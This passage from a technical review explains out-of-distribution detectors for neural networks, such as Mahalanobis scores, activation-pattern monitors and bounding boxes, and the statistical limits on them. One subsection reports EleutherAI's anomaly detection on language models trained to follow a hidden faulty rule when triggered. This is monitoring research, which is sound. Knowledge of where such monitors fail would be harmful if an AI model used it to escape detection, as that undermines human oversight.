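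The full method of Lee and colleagues also uses earlier layers. In a convolutional layer, the units that share the same weights form a channel, with one activation for each position in the image. Lee and colleagues averaged each channel over all positions, computed a Mahalanobis score after each main block of the network and took a weighted sum of the scores. Before scoring each image, they also altered it slightly to lower its score, which can widen the gap between the scores of normal and OOD images.

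Lee and colleagues chose the weights and the size of the alteration using 1,000 normal images and 1,000 OOD images from the same collection that they later tested on. Abdelzad, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output*, object that this produces a separate detector for every OOD collection, each biased towards the images used to tune it. Nobody knows in advance which unusual images will turn up. Lee and colleagues anticipated this problem and also tuned the method on adversarial images made from normal ones, which needs no OOD collection. *Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection* (2021) drops the tuned combination of layers. Most later work uses only the features.

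### Two repairs to the Mahalanobis distance

#### Subtracting what all classes share

The Mahalanobis score is a sum over directions. If λ_d is the normal variance along the d-th principal direction of S, and l_d is the image's deviation along it, then

s = Σ_d l_d² / λ_d

For a normal image, every direction adds about 1 to the sum on average, whether or not it helps to tell classes apart. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) examined this sum for a CIFAR-100 network, with CIFAR-10 images as OOD. The OOD images had clearly higher values than normal images in the 120 directions with the most variance, and about the same values in all the others. Those other directions made up much of the total and hid the difference.

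Their remedy, the relative Mahalanobis distance, fits one more Gaussian to all training images regardless of class. If MD_c is the squared distance to class c and MD₀ the squared distance to the overall Gaussian, the score is

s = min_c (MD_c − MD₀)

Suppose a normal image scores 3 in the informative directions and 40 in the rest, while an image of a new class scores 9 and 30. The totals are 43 and 39, so the normal image looks more unusual. The overall Gaussian covers all the classes at once, so it is wider in the informative directions and might give scores of only 1 and 2 there. In the other directions it gives nearly the same 40 and 30. Subtracting these scores from the original totals leaves about 2 for the normal image and 7 for the new class, so the image of the new class now correctly scores higher.

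Ren and colleagues also simulated data with a single informative direction, on which the plain distance reached an AUROC of 0.83 and the relative distance reached 1. But when they trained large pretrained networks further on labelled examples, the plain distance did about as well as the relative one in most tests, perhaps because the extra training had removed many uninformative directions. For a classifier of DNA sequences, however, detection with the plain distance got worse as training continued, even though the classifier's accuracy rose. The same detector can therefore give different results on two versions of one network.

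#### Removing the length of the features

*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) traces another fault to the length of the feature vector (the square root of the sum of its squared features). In high dimensions, a Gaussian produces vectors of nearly constant length. With 1,000 independent features of mean 0 and variance 1, the typical length is 31.6, with a standard deviation of only about 0.7. In SwinV2, a vision transformer, the lengths varied far more than they would under the fitted Gaussians, both between classes and within them.

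In that network, the Mahalanobis score rose with the length of the feature vector, whether or not the image was normal, so OOD images with short vectors were classed as normal. Plain black or single-colour images often have short vectors because they activate few units strongly, so a detector could accept images that a person would easily reject. In a test with 17 kinds of simple artificial image, the plain Mahalanobis distance failed on 5 kinds in one network, 10 in another and 14 in a third.

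Mahalanobis++ divides every feature vector by its length before computing the means, the covariance and the score:

f̂(x) = f(x) / ‖f(x)‖

Normalising scales each feature vector to length 1, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.6, 0.8) and only the direction counts. With normalised features, all three networks passed all 17 tests. The classes also fitted a shared covariance better. Müller and Hein measured how far the variances of single classes departed from the shared ones, with 0 as a perfect match. This deviation fell from 0.26 to 0.12 in SwinV2 and from 0.24 to 0.15 in DeiT3. In a third transformer, whose feature lengths already behaved as a Gaussian predicts, it stayed at 0.05 and detection did not improve. Normalisation therefore seems to help only when feature lengths don't fit the Gaussian, which supports their explanation.

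Discarding the length of the feature vector could make blur harder to detect. Kang and colleagues found that blur can shrink activations, and if it only halved every feature, the normalised features would not change. The common shift that Murphy and colleagues measured would at least partly remain after normalisation. How well Mahalanobis++ detects blur must therefore depend on how much the blur changes the direction of the features.

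### Detectors that do not assume a Gaussian

#### Distance to the nearest training images

A Gaussian treats the centre of each class as the most normal point, but there may be no training images near it. Suppose the dog class is described by a single feature, which is close to −3 for dogs facing left and close to 3 for dogs facing right. The mean is 0 and the standard deviation is about 3. An image with a feature value of 0 gets a Mahalanobis score of 0, the lowest possible, even though no dog in the training set has a value near 0.

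Sun and colleagues introduced a nearest-neighbour detector in 2022 that avoids this. As Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, the detector stores the feature vectors of training images without fitting a distribution to them. The anomaly score is the distance from the new image's features to the k-th closest stored vector. In the example, the image at 0 would score about 3, and most real dogs would score close to 0. Choosing k greater than 1 stops a single odd training image from making everything near it look normal.

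The vectors are first scaled to length 1. For two such vectors a and b,

‖a − b‖² = 2 − 2 cos(a, b)

so the distance depends only on the angle between them. Like Mahalanobis++, the detector then ignores any change that only shortens the features.

This flexibility requires more memory. ResNet-50, a common ImageNet network, has 2,048 features. Storing them for 1.2 million training images takes about 10 gigabytes, whereas the class means and shared covariance of the Mahalanobis detector take about 25 megabytes. Storing features for only some of the images reduces memory use. Lakkapragada and colleagues also tried projecting the features onto the directions in which training images vary most, keeping 128 directions for the smaller datasets. If the informative directions are among those kept, as Ren and colleagues found for CIFAR-100, the projection also removes some noise. But the detector can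 no longer detect an OOD image that differs from the training images only in a discarded direction.

#### Which channels are active together

A Gram matrix measures how strongly the channels of a convolutional layer activate together. Each entry is the sum, over all positions, of the product of two channels' activations. If one channel has activations of 1, 0 and 2 at three positions and another has 2, 1 and 0, their entry is 1×2 + 0×1 + 2×0 = 2. If the second channel were identical to the first, the entry would be 5. The matrix shows which patterns tend to appear in the same places, but not where those places are.

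A Gram-matrix detector records the lowest and highest value of each Gram-matrix entry among the training images of each class. A new image's anomaly score measures how far its entries fall outside the ranges for its predicted class, summed over several layers. The detector doesn't fit a Gaussian, and it uses relations between units that a check of single units would miss. However, the number of entries grows quickly with the number of channels, and a layer with 64 channels has 2,080 different entries. *Neuron Activation Coverage* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) compares its own detector with many others, including this one.

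### Recording which units are on

*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) takes a different approach, drawn from the checking of safety-critical software. Its monitor reduces each activation in a late layer to one bit, 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. For every class, it stores the patterns of all training images that the network classified correctly. A new image passes if its pattern matches or is close enough to one stored for its predicted class.

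The monitor measures closeness by Hamming distance, the number of units whose on/off state differs. Suppose a layer has six units, the tolerance is one flipped unit, and the monitor has stored three patterns for the digit 7: 110100, 110110 and 100101.

| New image's pattern | Distance to 110100 | Distance to 110110 | Distance to 100101 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110100 | 0 | 1 | 2 | accept |
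| 110101 | 1 | 2 | 1 | accept |
| 111101 | 2 | 3 | 2 | flag |
| 001011 | 6 | 5 | 4 | flag |

The second image passes although no training image produced its pattern. The third would pass with a tolerance of two. Six units have 64 possible patterns. The monitor accepts 3 of them with no tolerance, 17 with a tolerance of one and 41 with a tolerance of two. A small increase in tolerance can thus make a strict monitor accept most patterns.

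The monitor never flags a training image that the network classified correctly, and every alarm means that the image's pattern was absent from the accepted set. Cheng and colleagues value this certainty because it doesn't depend on any assumption about probabilities. But a new pattern can still be normal, particularly in a layer with many units, where even a large training set produces only a tiny fraction of the possible patterns.

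Cheng and colleagues stored the patterns in a binary decision diagram, a compact structure that is fast to search but impractical for more than about 200 units. For larger layers, they monitored only the units that most influenced the class score, which in the last hidden layer are usually those with the largest weights to that class. Their 2023 tutorial describes how other researchers have since removed the limit by storing the patterns in plain arrays and comparing them in parallel on graphics processors.

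On/off patterns don't record how strongly a unit is active. Activations of 0.01 and 50 both count as on, and if blur halved every activation, the pattern would not change. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) instead uses two bits per unit, enough to distinguish four ranges of activation.

### Boxes around the observed activations

*Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) keeps the activation values and records the lowest and highest for each unit. These limits form a rectangle for two units and a higher-dimensional box for more. In the paper's small example, four training images of one class have activations of (0.30, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.40, 0.48) and (0.52, 0.48). The box runs from 0.30 to 0.52 for the first unit and from 0.45 to 0.51 for the second. A new image at (0.45, 0.40) falls outside the box, so the detector flags it.

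One box per class may enclose a lot of empty space, so Henzinger and colleagues split each class into clusters and drew a box around each cluster. The monitor checks only the boxes of the predicted class. If a network labels an image as a 7 but its activations fall outside every box for 7, the monitor flags the image, even if the activations lie in a box for 1.

Boxes, like single-unit checks, can miss unusual combinations of ordinary values. In the Mahalanobis example, a box wide enough for most normal images would accept image B, because its feature values of 12 and 8 are each ordinary. Henzinger and colleagues also tried octagons, which limit the sum and difference of every pair of units as well. An octagon could well exclude B, because the difference between its two features is more than three standard deviations from normal. Octagons are slow because there are so many pairs to check.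 On MNIST, boxes in four layers detected more new digits than octagons in one layer, raised fewer false alarms and took 2 seconds instead of 121.

#### Gaps inside the range

A unit might be nearly off for some normal images and strongly on for the rest. A box would accept the values in between, even though normal images almost never produce them. Neuron activation coverage, by Liu and colleagues, instead builds a histogram for each unit from the training images.

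It first combines a unit's activation z with the unit's influence on the output. The influence, g, is the rate at which a small change in z would move the class probabilities away from an even split. The combined state is

ẑ = 1 / (1 + exp(−α z g))

where α sets how steeply the state responds. A unit without any influence has a state of 0.5. If the histogram has density κ at a given state, the coverage of that state is

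Φ = min(κ, r) / r

With r = 2, a state at density 5 gets full coverage of 1, one at density 0.5 gets 0.25, and one that never occurred in training gets 0. The detector averages the coverage over all units in each layer and adds up these averages. Low total coverage means the image is unusual.

The cap r stops very common states from dominating the average. If r is too low, a few stray activations in training are enough to make a state look fully normal. Because each unit has its own histogram, an unusual combination of ordinary states can still go undetected, although g adds some information from the rest of the network.

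#### Counting how many limits an image breaks

The original box monitor only accepts or rejects, so an image that breaks one limit out of hundreds gets the same result as one that breaks them all. Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring, the method of Yahiaoui and colleagues, counts how many limits the image breaks in each box. The score for each class is the lowest count among that class's boxes.

If the network's prediction is uncertain, the method can weight the number of broken limits for each class by that class's softmax probability. Suppose an image breaks 3 limits for the digit 7, which has a probability of 0.8, and 10 limits for the digit 1, which has a probability of 0.2. The score is then 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 10 = 4.4.

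Yahiaoui and colleagues also adapted boxes to convolutional layers. Limits on every position would react to an object moving across the image, so they instead describe each channel by its lowest activation, its highest activation and the fraction of positions where it is active. They scale the lowest and highest values, as they do the features, to remove overall length. They acknowledge that this makes the detector less sensitive to changes that are mainly in magnitude. The fraction of active positions needs no such scaling, so it could still reveal a blur that switched off many positions.

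They cluster the images using only these fractions, which keeps the number of dimensions manageable. The number of clusters in a class is roughly the square root of its number of training images. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 images per class, which gives about 70 clusters of about 70 images each. CIFAR-100 has 500 per class, which gives about 22 clusters of about 23 images each. The limits of such a small cluster depend on its few most extreme images, and in their tests on CIFAR-100, adding clusters slightly worsened near-OOD detection.

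### Which layer to use

Cheng et al. and Henzinger et al. chose layers near the output, reasoning that these represent the content of an image rather than its edges and colours. Abdelzad et al. argued against this choice because the last layers learn to separate the known classes from one another, which may not separate normal images from everything else.

To test the idea, they averaged the size of the activations in each channel. For each layer, they trained a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around a single set of points. They picked the layer that best separated normal images from one OOD collection. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the same layer was best for all four OOD collections they tried. The best layer was an early one in all their networks. However, all four collections differ from CIFAR-10 in their source as well as their content, so an early layer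 may have worked because it responds to differences in colour, texture or image processing.

Yahiaoui and colleagues tested near-OOD and far-OOD images separately. They started with the features alone and added convolutional layers, working backwards from the end of the network.

| Layers used | CIFAR-10, far-OOD | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | CIFAR-100, far-OOD | CIFAR-100, near-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
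| features only | 0.925 | 0.900 | 0.835 | 0.796 |
| plus last two convolutional layers | 0.945 | 0.907 | 0.880 | 0.775 |
| plus last four convolutional layers | 0.955 | 0.907 | 0.899 | 0.762 |

The figures are AUROC. Earlier layers improved detection of far-OOD images on both datasets. For near-OOD images, they made almost no difference to detection on CIFAR-10 and worsened it on CIFAR-100, where the near-OOD images share edges, colours and textures with the training set. This fits Wang and colleagues' ResNet-18 results, in which house numbers stood out in early layers and new classes only in later ones. Both positions on layers may therefore be right, for different kinds of unusual image.

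The best layer for detecting blur may also depend on how the classifier was trained, since blur hardly changed the activations in the deepest layer examined in VGG-16 once the network had been trained on blurred images.

### Classes, data and the boundary

| Detector | What it stores | Separate for each class? | How to loosen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | means and one covariance matrix | means only | raise the threshold |
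| Relative Mahalanobis | the same, plus an overall mean and covariance | partly | raise the threshold |
| Nearest neighbour | feature vectors of training images | no | raise the threshold |
| Gram matrices | ranges of products of channels | yes | raise the threshold |
| On/off patterns | patterns seen in training | yes | allow more flipped units |
| Boxes | lowest and highest activations | yes | enlarge the boxes |
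| Activation coverage | one histogram per unit | no | lower the required coverage |
| Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring | lowest and highest channel summaries | yes | allow more broken limits |

Fitting a separate model to each class describes normal activations more tightly and can reveal a mismatch between an image's activations and its label, but it leaves less data for each model. A CIFAR-100 class has 500 training images, too few to estimate an invertible covariance matrix for the 512 features of a ResNet-18. Sharing one matrix among all 100 classes solves this but requires assuming that every class varies in the same way. Detectors that use a single model for all classes also avoid the data shortage, but they can accept an image as normal because it resembles a class other than the one the network predicted.

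The amount of data affects each summary differently. Averages stabilize with fairly little data, and Lee and colleagues found that their detector still worked well when they trained a CIFAR-10 network on a small part of the data. Boxes depend on extreme values, so each additional training image can enlarge a box but never shrink it. Henzinger and colleagues had fewer than 1,000 images per class for a set of German traffic signs, which was too few for the boxes to stop growing, so they enlarged each box by 10%. More data brings the risk that a single mislabelled image will permanently enlarge a box.

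Large pretrained models can reduce the need for data much further. Kahya and colleagues built a detector for microscope slides from one example slide and a written description per class. A model pretrained to match pathology images with text converted the slide and the description into vectors, and the average of the two served as the summary of the class.

The last choice is the tolerance, or how loose to make the boundary. Cheng and colleagues measured its effect by monitoring 40 units in an MNIST network that misclassified 1.19% of unseen digits.

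| Flipped units allowed | Digits flagged | Flagged digits with a wrong label | Share of all wrong labels caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% | 16% |

The last column can be calculated from the others and the error rate. Cheng and colleagues stress that a looser monitor rarely raises an alarm, and that its alarms are more often correct. It also misses most of the errors that the strict monitor caught. On traffic signs, where they monitored only the stop sign and 21 of the layer's 84 units, the strict monitor flagged 33% of images. Allowing three flipped units reduced this to 4.6%.

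Cheng and colleagues propose tuning the detector to catch classification errors by increasing its tolerance until an alarm is likely to mean that the classifier mislabeled the image. The usual threshold accepts 95% of normal images, which fixes the false alarm rate at 5%. Both rules use only normal images, so neither determines how many blurred or OOD images the detector will catch.

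## How the spread of normal inputs limits detection

Blur can shift every image's activations far from those of its sharp version. Researchers can measure this shift by comparing the two versions, but a detector in use receives only one, so it must distinguish the effect of blur from the ordinary differences between images.

Suppose three sharp photographs have anomaly scores of 2, 5 and 9, and blur adds 3 to each. The blurred scores are 5, 8 and 12. An image that scores 5 could be the first photograph blurred or the second one sharp. Across the nine pairs of blurred and sharp scores, the AUROC is 6.5 / 9 ≈ 0.72. If the sharp photographs had scored 2, 2.5 and 3, the same blur would have given an AUROC of 1.

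### Separation and AUROC

Let normal images have a mean score of μ₀ and blurred or OOD images a mean of μ₁, with the same standard deviation σ in both groups. The separation is

d′ = (μ₁ − μ₀) / σ

If both groups of scores follow a Gaussian, d′ fixes the AUROC. Take one score Y from the blurred images and one score X from the normal ones. Their difference Y − X is also Gaussian, with mean μ₁ − μ₀. Its variance is 2σ², because the variances of independent quantities add up. AUROC is the chance that Y − X is above zero:

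AUROC = Φ(d′ / √2)

Here Φ(z), the standard normal distribution function, is the chance that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. The threshold that accepts 95% of normal images lies 1.645σ above their mean, so

FPR95 = Φ(1.645 − d′)

| Shift in mean score | Standard deviation | d′ | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.98 | 9% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.92 | 36% |
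| 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.76 | 74% |
| 3 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 87% |

Blur has the same effect in every row, and only the variation among normal images differs. As that variation increases, an excellent detector becomes one that accepts most blurred images.

The scores of normal inputs vary for many reasons. If handwriting alone gives them a standard deviation of 1, and independent changes in position and background contribute standard deviations of 2 each, the total is √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3. With the difference in mean scores fixed at 3, d′ falls from 3 to 1. Varied images don't always produce equally varied activations, though. Training can remove some of the variation because the features need not encode backgrounds that don't help identify the object.

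### Many directions, one score

The Mahalanobis detector adds up deviations in every direction of the feature space, including directions that blur does not change. With k directions, each rescaled to variance 1, the squared distance of a normal image from its class mean is a sum of k squared Gaussian variables. Each square has mean 1 and variance 2, so the sum has mean k and variance 2k.

Now suppose that blur shifts all features by the same vector, of length δ in these rescaled units. If a is the part of the shift along one direction, the deviation l there becomes l + a, and its square is l² + 2al + a². The a² terms add δ² to the mean of the total, and the 2al terms add 4δ² to its variance. Treating both totals as roughly Gaussian gives

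AUROC ≈ Φ(δ² / √(4k + 4δ²))

| Directions k | AUROC for δ = 3 | AUROC if the detector knows the direction of the shift |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| 128 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| 512 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| 2,048 | 0.54 | 0.98 |

With the 512 features of ResNet-18, normal scores would average 512 with a standard deviation of 32, and a shift of δ = 3 would add only 9 to the average. To bring the AUROC back to 0.98, δ would have to rise to about 10.3.

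The detector in the last column measures the deviation only along the shift. If Δ is the shift before rescaling, its score is

s = Δᵀ S⁻¹ (f − μ_c)

and its separation is exactly δ, however many other directions there are. Anyone who wants to catch one known kind of blur can estimate Δ by blurring normal images. Murphy and colleagues needed only 64 altered images to estimate a common shift well enough to improve accuracy. The shift that an unfamiliar class will cause is not available in advance.

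Directions that improve detection of one OOD collection can also worsen detection of others. Li and colleagues computed 32 principal directions from a small vision transformer's features for ImageNet photographs and one OOD collection, ImageNet-OOD. Using only those directions improved Mahalanobis detection of ImageNet-OOD but made detection of textures and wildlife photographs significantly worse.

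Even knowing the direction in which OOD inputs differ helps only if their features separate from those of normal inputs. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on the features of both ImageNet and OOD photographs. In all four networks they tried, the oracle still misclassified many new examples from the harder collections. They treat the gap between its AUROC and 1 as an error that no feature-based detector can avoid. That is slightly too strong, since a curved boundary might separate features that a flat one cannot, but ordinary detectors are not trained on the OOD examples that the oracle used.

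#### A check on language models

Experiments on language models show a similar dependence on separation. EleutherAI, a research group, trained two models to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained one set of names and by a faulty rule when it contained another. Detectors then had to recognise the second case from the models' activations. For each layer, EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* compares the AUROC of the Mahalanobis detector with

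S = ‖μ(correct) − μ(faulty)‖² / total variance

where the two means are average activations and the total variance is summed over all directions. (MAD stands for mechanistic anomaly detection.) The points follow an S-shaped curve. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, report that no detector did well with a ratio below 0.01, and few did badly with a ratio above 0.1.

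The formula for k directions gives a similar range. Both models have 4,096 activations per layer. If the variance were equal in all directions, a ratio of 0.01 would give an AUROC of about 0.62, and a ratio of 0.1 would give more than 0.99. Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, so the agreement may be partly coincidence. Three layers reached a high AUROC despite a low ratio, perhaps because the two groups differed in directions with little ordinary variation. Such a difference barely changes the ratio, but the Mahalanobis distance magnifies it.

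A network can also reduce d′ by reacting less to the altered input. EleutherAI's *MAD research update* describes a small experiment with adversarial images. The Mahalanobis detector reached an AUROC of about 0.8 on a standard image classifier, but did no better than chance on a classifier trained to resist such images.

### Where the Gaussian assumptions fail

The formulas assume Gaussian scores or features, equal variation in every class, a shift that changes the mean but not the variation, and exact estimates of the means and covariance. Several of these assumptions do not hold for real networks.

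Müller and Hein subtracted the class means from the features of ImageNet training images and compared the results with a Gaussian. Extreme values were much more common in SwinV2 and DeiT3 than in a Gaussian. The features of a third vision transformer, trained with a carefully chosen mix of image alterations, fit a Gaussian closely, and the Mahalanobis detector worked far better on that network. At the usual 95% threshold, it wrongly accepted 31.3% of the photographs in NINCO, an OOD collection for ImageNet, compared with 58.2% for SwinV2, although SwinV2 was the more accurate classifier.

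Extreme values also make d′ a poor summary. Suppose 90% of the scores in each group have a standard deviation of 1 and the other 10% have a standard deviation of 5. The overall standard deviation is 1.84, so a shift of 3 gives a d′ of 1.63.

| | Predicted from d′ | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| FPR95 | 51% | 21% |

The formulas underestimate detection performance here because a few extreme scores inflate the standard deviation. But those scores also make detection itself worse, since without them the same shift would give an FPR95 of 9%.

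The overall false alarm rate doesn't show how much the rate differs between classes. If the scores of two equally common classes have the same mean but standard deviations of 1 and 2, a threshold that accepts 95% of all normal images flags about 0.5% of the first class and 10% of the second.

Perturbations can also change the variation itself. If the standard deviation is σ₀ for normal images and σ₁ for altered ones, the AUROC becomes

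AUROC = Φ((μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₀² + σ₁²))

When the normal and altered images have the same mean score, this AUROC is 0.5 whatever the two standard deviations are. If the altered images' scores have three times the standard deviation of the normal images' scores, the 95% threshold flags 29% of the altered images. If they have half the standard deviation, it flags almost none. An AUROC near 0.5 therefore does not prove that a perturbation left the scores unchanged.

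### Unusual images that are still normal

A photo of a dog in a costume, taken from above under red stage lights, may have features far from those of the average dog if the training set contains few such pictures. A detector that measures this distance then gives the photo a high anomaly score, even though it shows a dog. Li and colleagues distinguish such outliers, which can come from a rare part of the training distribution, from images that come from a different distribution, but a distance score rises for both.

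The false alarms are the normal images that score above the threshold, and these are mostly unusual examples, such as rare breeds or odd handwriting. Raising the threshold enough to stop flagging them means the detector also misses every blurred or out-of-distribution image with the same scores.

A normal image can also score high for a reason unrelated to its content, such as a long feature vector in SwinV2. When Müller and Hein lengthened the feature vectors of OOD images, the images became easier to detect, and shortening the vectors had the opposite effect. This is good evidence that length itself affected the score.

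### Why the most probable point is not typical

A low anomaly score can be suspicious too. In a Gaussian with 512 independent directions of variance 1, the density (probability per unit of volume) is highest at the centre, but almost no samples lie there because the volume near the centre is tiny.

The squared Mahalanobis distance averages about 512 for normal images, with a standard deviation of 32. An image exactly at the centre scores 0, which is 16 standard deviations below that average, but a detector that flags only high scores accepts it. Blur could also make images score too low to be flagged. If it halved every deviation from the class mean, the average score would fall to 128. The AUROC would then be close to 0, even though the two groups of scores would hardly overlap.

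*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) uses this idea to explain why generative models can give high densities to unfamiliar images. These models learn a density p(x) for whole images, and researchers had expected it to be low for unfamiliar ones. Glow, a generative model, gave higher densities to photographs of house numbers than to the CIFAR-10 images it was trained on. A model trained on pictures of clothes gave its highest density to an all-black image, although it never produced that image when researchers sampled from it.

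Nalisnick and colleagues therefore test whether images are typical, not just whether they are probable. For a batch of M images, they compute

T = | (1/M) Σ −log p(x_m) − H |

where H is the average of −log p over the training images. They flag the batch if T is too large, so densities can be suspiciously high as well as suspiciously low. To set the limit, they repeatedly draw batches from normal images that they kept out of training.

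The same two-sided check would catch the shrunken features in the example above, but it would be worse at detecting upward shifts. With the false alarm rate held at 5%, each side gets only 2.5%, so the upper limit moves from 1.645 to 1.96 standard deviations. For a plain upward shift with d′ = 3, FPR95 would rise from 9% to 15%.

### Scoring many images together

If a camera lens goes out of focus, every later image is blurred, and a detector can pool the evidence. Averaging the scores of n independent images leaves the difference between the means at μ₁ − μ₀ but reduces the standard deviation to σ / √n. The separation of the averages is therefore

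d′(n) = √n × d′

With d′ = 1, nine images are enough to raise the separation to 3 and the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.98.

The number of images needed for detection depends on what the detector averages. In the example with 512 directions and δ = 3, averaging the images' Mahalanobis scores takes about 115 images to reach an AUROC of 0.98. Averaging their feature deviations first, then computing one distance, takes about 12. This is because the random deviations cancel out before the detector squares them, while the common shift remains. The advantage disappears if blur moves each image in a different direction.

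#### Evidence from image batches

The tests by Nalisnick and colleagues show how much batch size can matter. These are the shares of batches that their typicality test flagged, using Glow:

| Training images | Test images | 2 per batch | 10 per batch | 25 per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | house numbers | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST digits | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

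The test flagged at most 2% of normal batches in these cases. The first row fits the √n rule. A detection rate of 42% for batches of two images corresponds to a d′ of roughly 1.6 for single images, and the rule then predicts a rate of more than 99% for batches of ten.

Larger batches can't help if normal and out-of-distribution inputs have the same average density. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images per batch. When Glow was trained on celebrity photographs, the average density of the CIFAR images was even closer to the training average than that of new celebrity photographs.

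In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) ran a broader comparison on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They altered test images with noise, rotation, movement, zoom or adversarial changes, or removed some images of one class. They compared batches of 10 to 10,000 test images with unaltered ones. Their best method passed the images through a ResNet-18 classifier, compared the distribution of each softmax output between the two groups, and corrected for running several tests.

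| Images in the batch | Small shifts detected | Medium shifts detected | Large shifts detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 14% | 32% |
| 100 | 14% | 38% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 40% | 66% | 96% |
| 10,000 | 54% | 76% | 100% |

Detection depended on the representation as well as the number of images. Across all shifts, a test on the softmax outputs had a 47% detection rate with 50 images, while the same kind of test on raw pixels needed 500 images to match that. Rabanser and colleagues pooled the results for the two datasets and did not test blur, so these figures do not show whether detection differs between digits and photographs or how often the tests detect blurred batches.

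Batches that mix altered and unaltered images are harder to detect. If a fraction q of the images has shifted, the average shifts by q(μ₁ − μ₀), so the same separation requires 1/q² times as many images, or 100 times as many for q = 10%. In tests by Rabanser and colleagues, batches of 10,000 images with 10% altered had a detection rate of 66%, close to the 64% for batches of 100 with every image altered. The rule fits less well for smaller batches. The rate was 54% for batches of 1,000 with 10% altered, but 26% for batches of 10 with every image altered.

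Large batches can also reveal differences that don't matter. Rabanser and colleagues found a statistically clear difference between MNIST's original training and test sets. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right. This difference did not harm the classifier, so a batch alarm is not always a reason to distrust the labels.

#### Using a batch to find the direction

In its work on language models, EleutherAI reported that methods with access to a whole batch of test data did better than methods that scored one input at a time. In its first research update, the best single-input method, the Mahalanobis distance, had an average AUROC of 0.87 on Mistral 7B, compared with 0.94 for the best batch method.

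The batch method, quantum entropy, still scores each input separately, so its gain does not come from averaging scores. It works in three steps.

1. Rescale the test activations so that normal data would vary equally in every direction.
2. Find the direction in which the test batch varies most. If many inputs share the same anomaly, this direction is likely to separate them from the normal ones.
3. Score each input by a blend of its Mahalanobis distance and its distance along that direction.

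The method thus uses the batch to estimate the direction that the direction-aware detector was given in advance. In the example with 512 directions, having that direction raised the AUROC from 0.58 to 0.98.

The gain from using a batch method depends on the model and the method. Johnston and colleagues report that on Mistral, quantum entropy, a batch method, had an average AUROC of 0.936, compared with 0.852 for the best single-input method. On Llama 3.1 8B, the averages were only 0.791 and 0.762. Two other batch methods did worse on Mistral than the best single-input method, with 0.778 and 0.828. The faulty answers in each task all followed one fixed rule, and EleutherAI notes that a batch might offer no such advantage if every anomaly were of a new kind.

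#### When a batch is no help

Averaging scores over n images makes a single odd image harder to detect. Its contribution to the average shrinks by a factor of n, while the random variation shrinks only by √n, so the separation falls from d′ to d′ / √n. An image with a d′ of 3 on its own has a separation of 0.3 in an average over 100 images. A detector that must stop one unfamiliar object before a machine acts on the label therefore has to rely on the score of that object's image alone.

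The √n rule also requires independent images. A hundred video frames of the same dog share its pose, its coat and the background. If the scores of any two frames have a correlation ρ, n frames are worth only

n(effective) = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent images. With ρ = 0.1, a hundred frames are worth about nine, and no number of frames is worth more than ten.

### What more data cannot guarantee

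Better estimates of normal activations reduce one source of error, but they don't help predict which other images will appear. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) work out the consequences in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, a longer version of a 2022 conference paper. They call detection learnable if, as the training set grows, one algorithm trained only on normal images approaches the best performance its family of detectors allows. The same algorithm must do this for every pair of normal and OOD distributions under consideration.

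Leaving aside wrong class labels, a detector makes two kinds of error. It can flag normal images, at a rate R(in), or accept OOD images, at a rate R(out). If α is the unknown share of OOD images, learnability requires

min [(1 − α)R(in) + αR(out)] = (1 − α) min R(in) + α min R(out)

Suppose the family includes a detector that accepts everything and one that flags everything. The first has R(in) = 0 and the second has R(out) = 0, so the right side is zero. If the normal and OOD distributions overlap, no single detector can make both errors zero, so the left side is positive and the condition fails.

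With d′ = 1 and equal numbers of normal and OOD images, the threshold with the fewest errors lies halfway between the normal and OOD means, and it still misclassifies 31% of the images. If only one image in a thousand is OOD, the best threshold lies more than seven standard deviations above the normal mean, where it flags almost nothing. The best threshold therefore depends on the proportion of OOD images, which can't be estimated from the normal training images.

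AUROC does not depend on how common OOD images are, but Fang and colleagues prove a similar impossibility result for it, because different OOD distributions can require different rankings of the same images. They also prove that detection can be unlearnable even when the normal and OOD distributions do not overlap, because an OOD image might lie in any gap between the training images, however small.

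These theorems rule out a detector that works for every possible OOD distribution, but a detector may still do well on a particular collection. Fang and colleagues show that detection is learnable for a finite number of normal datasets if, for each dataset, one detector can come close to the lowest error on the normal images and on every allowed OOD distribution at once. They conclude that far-OOD images, which have clearly different content and style, can meet the requirements.

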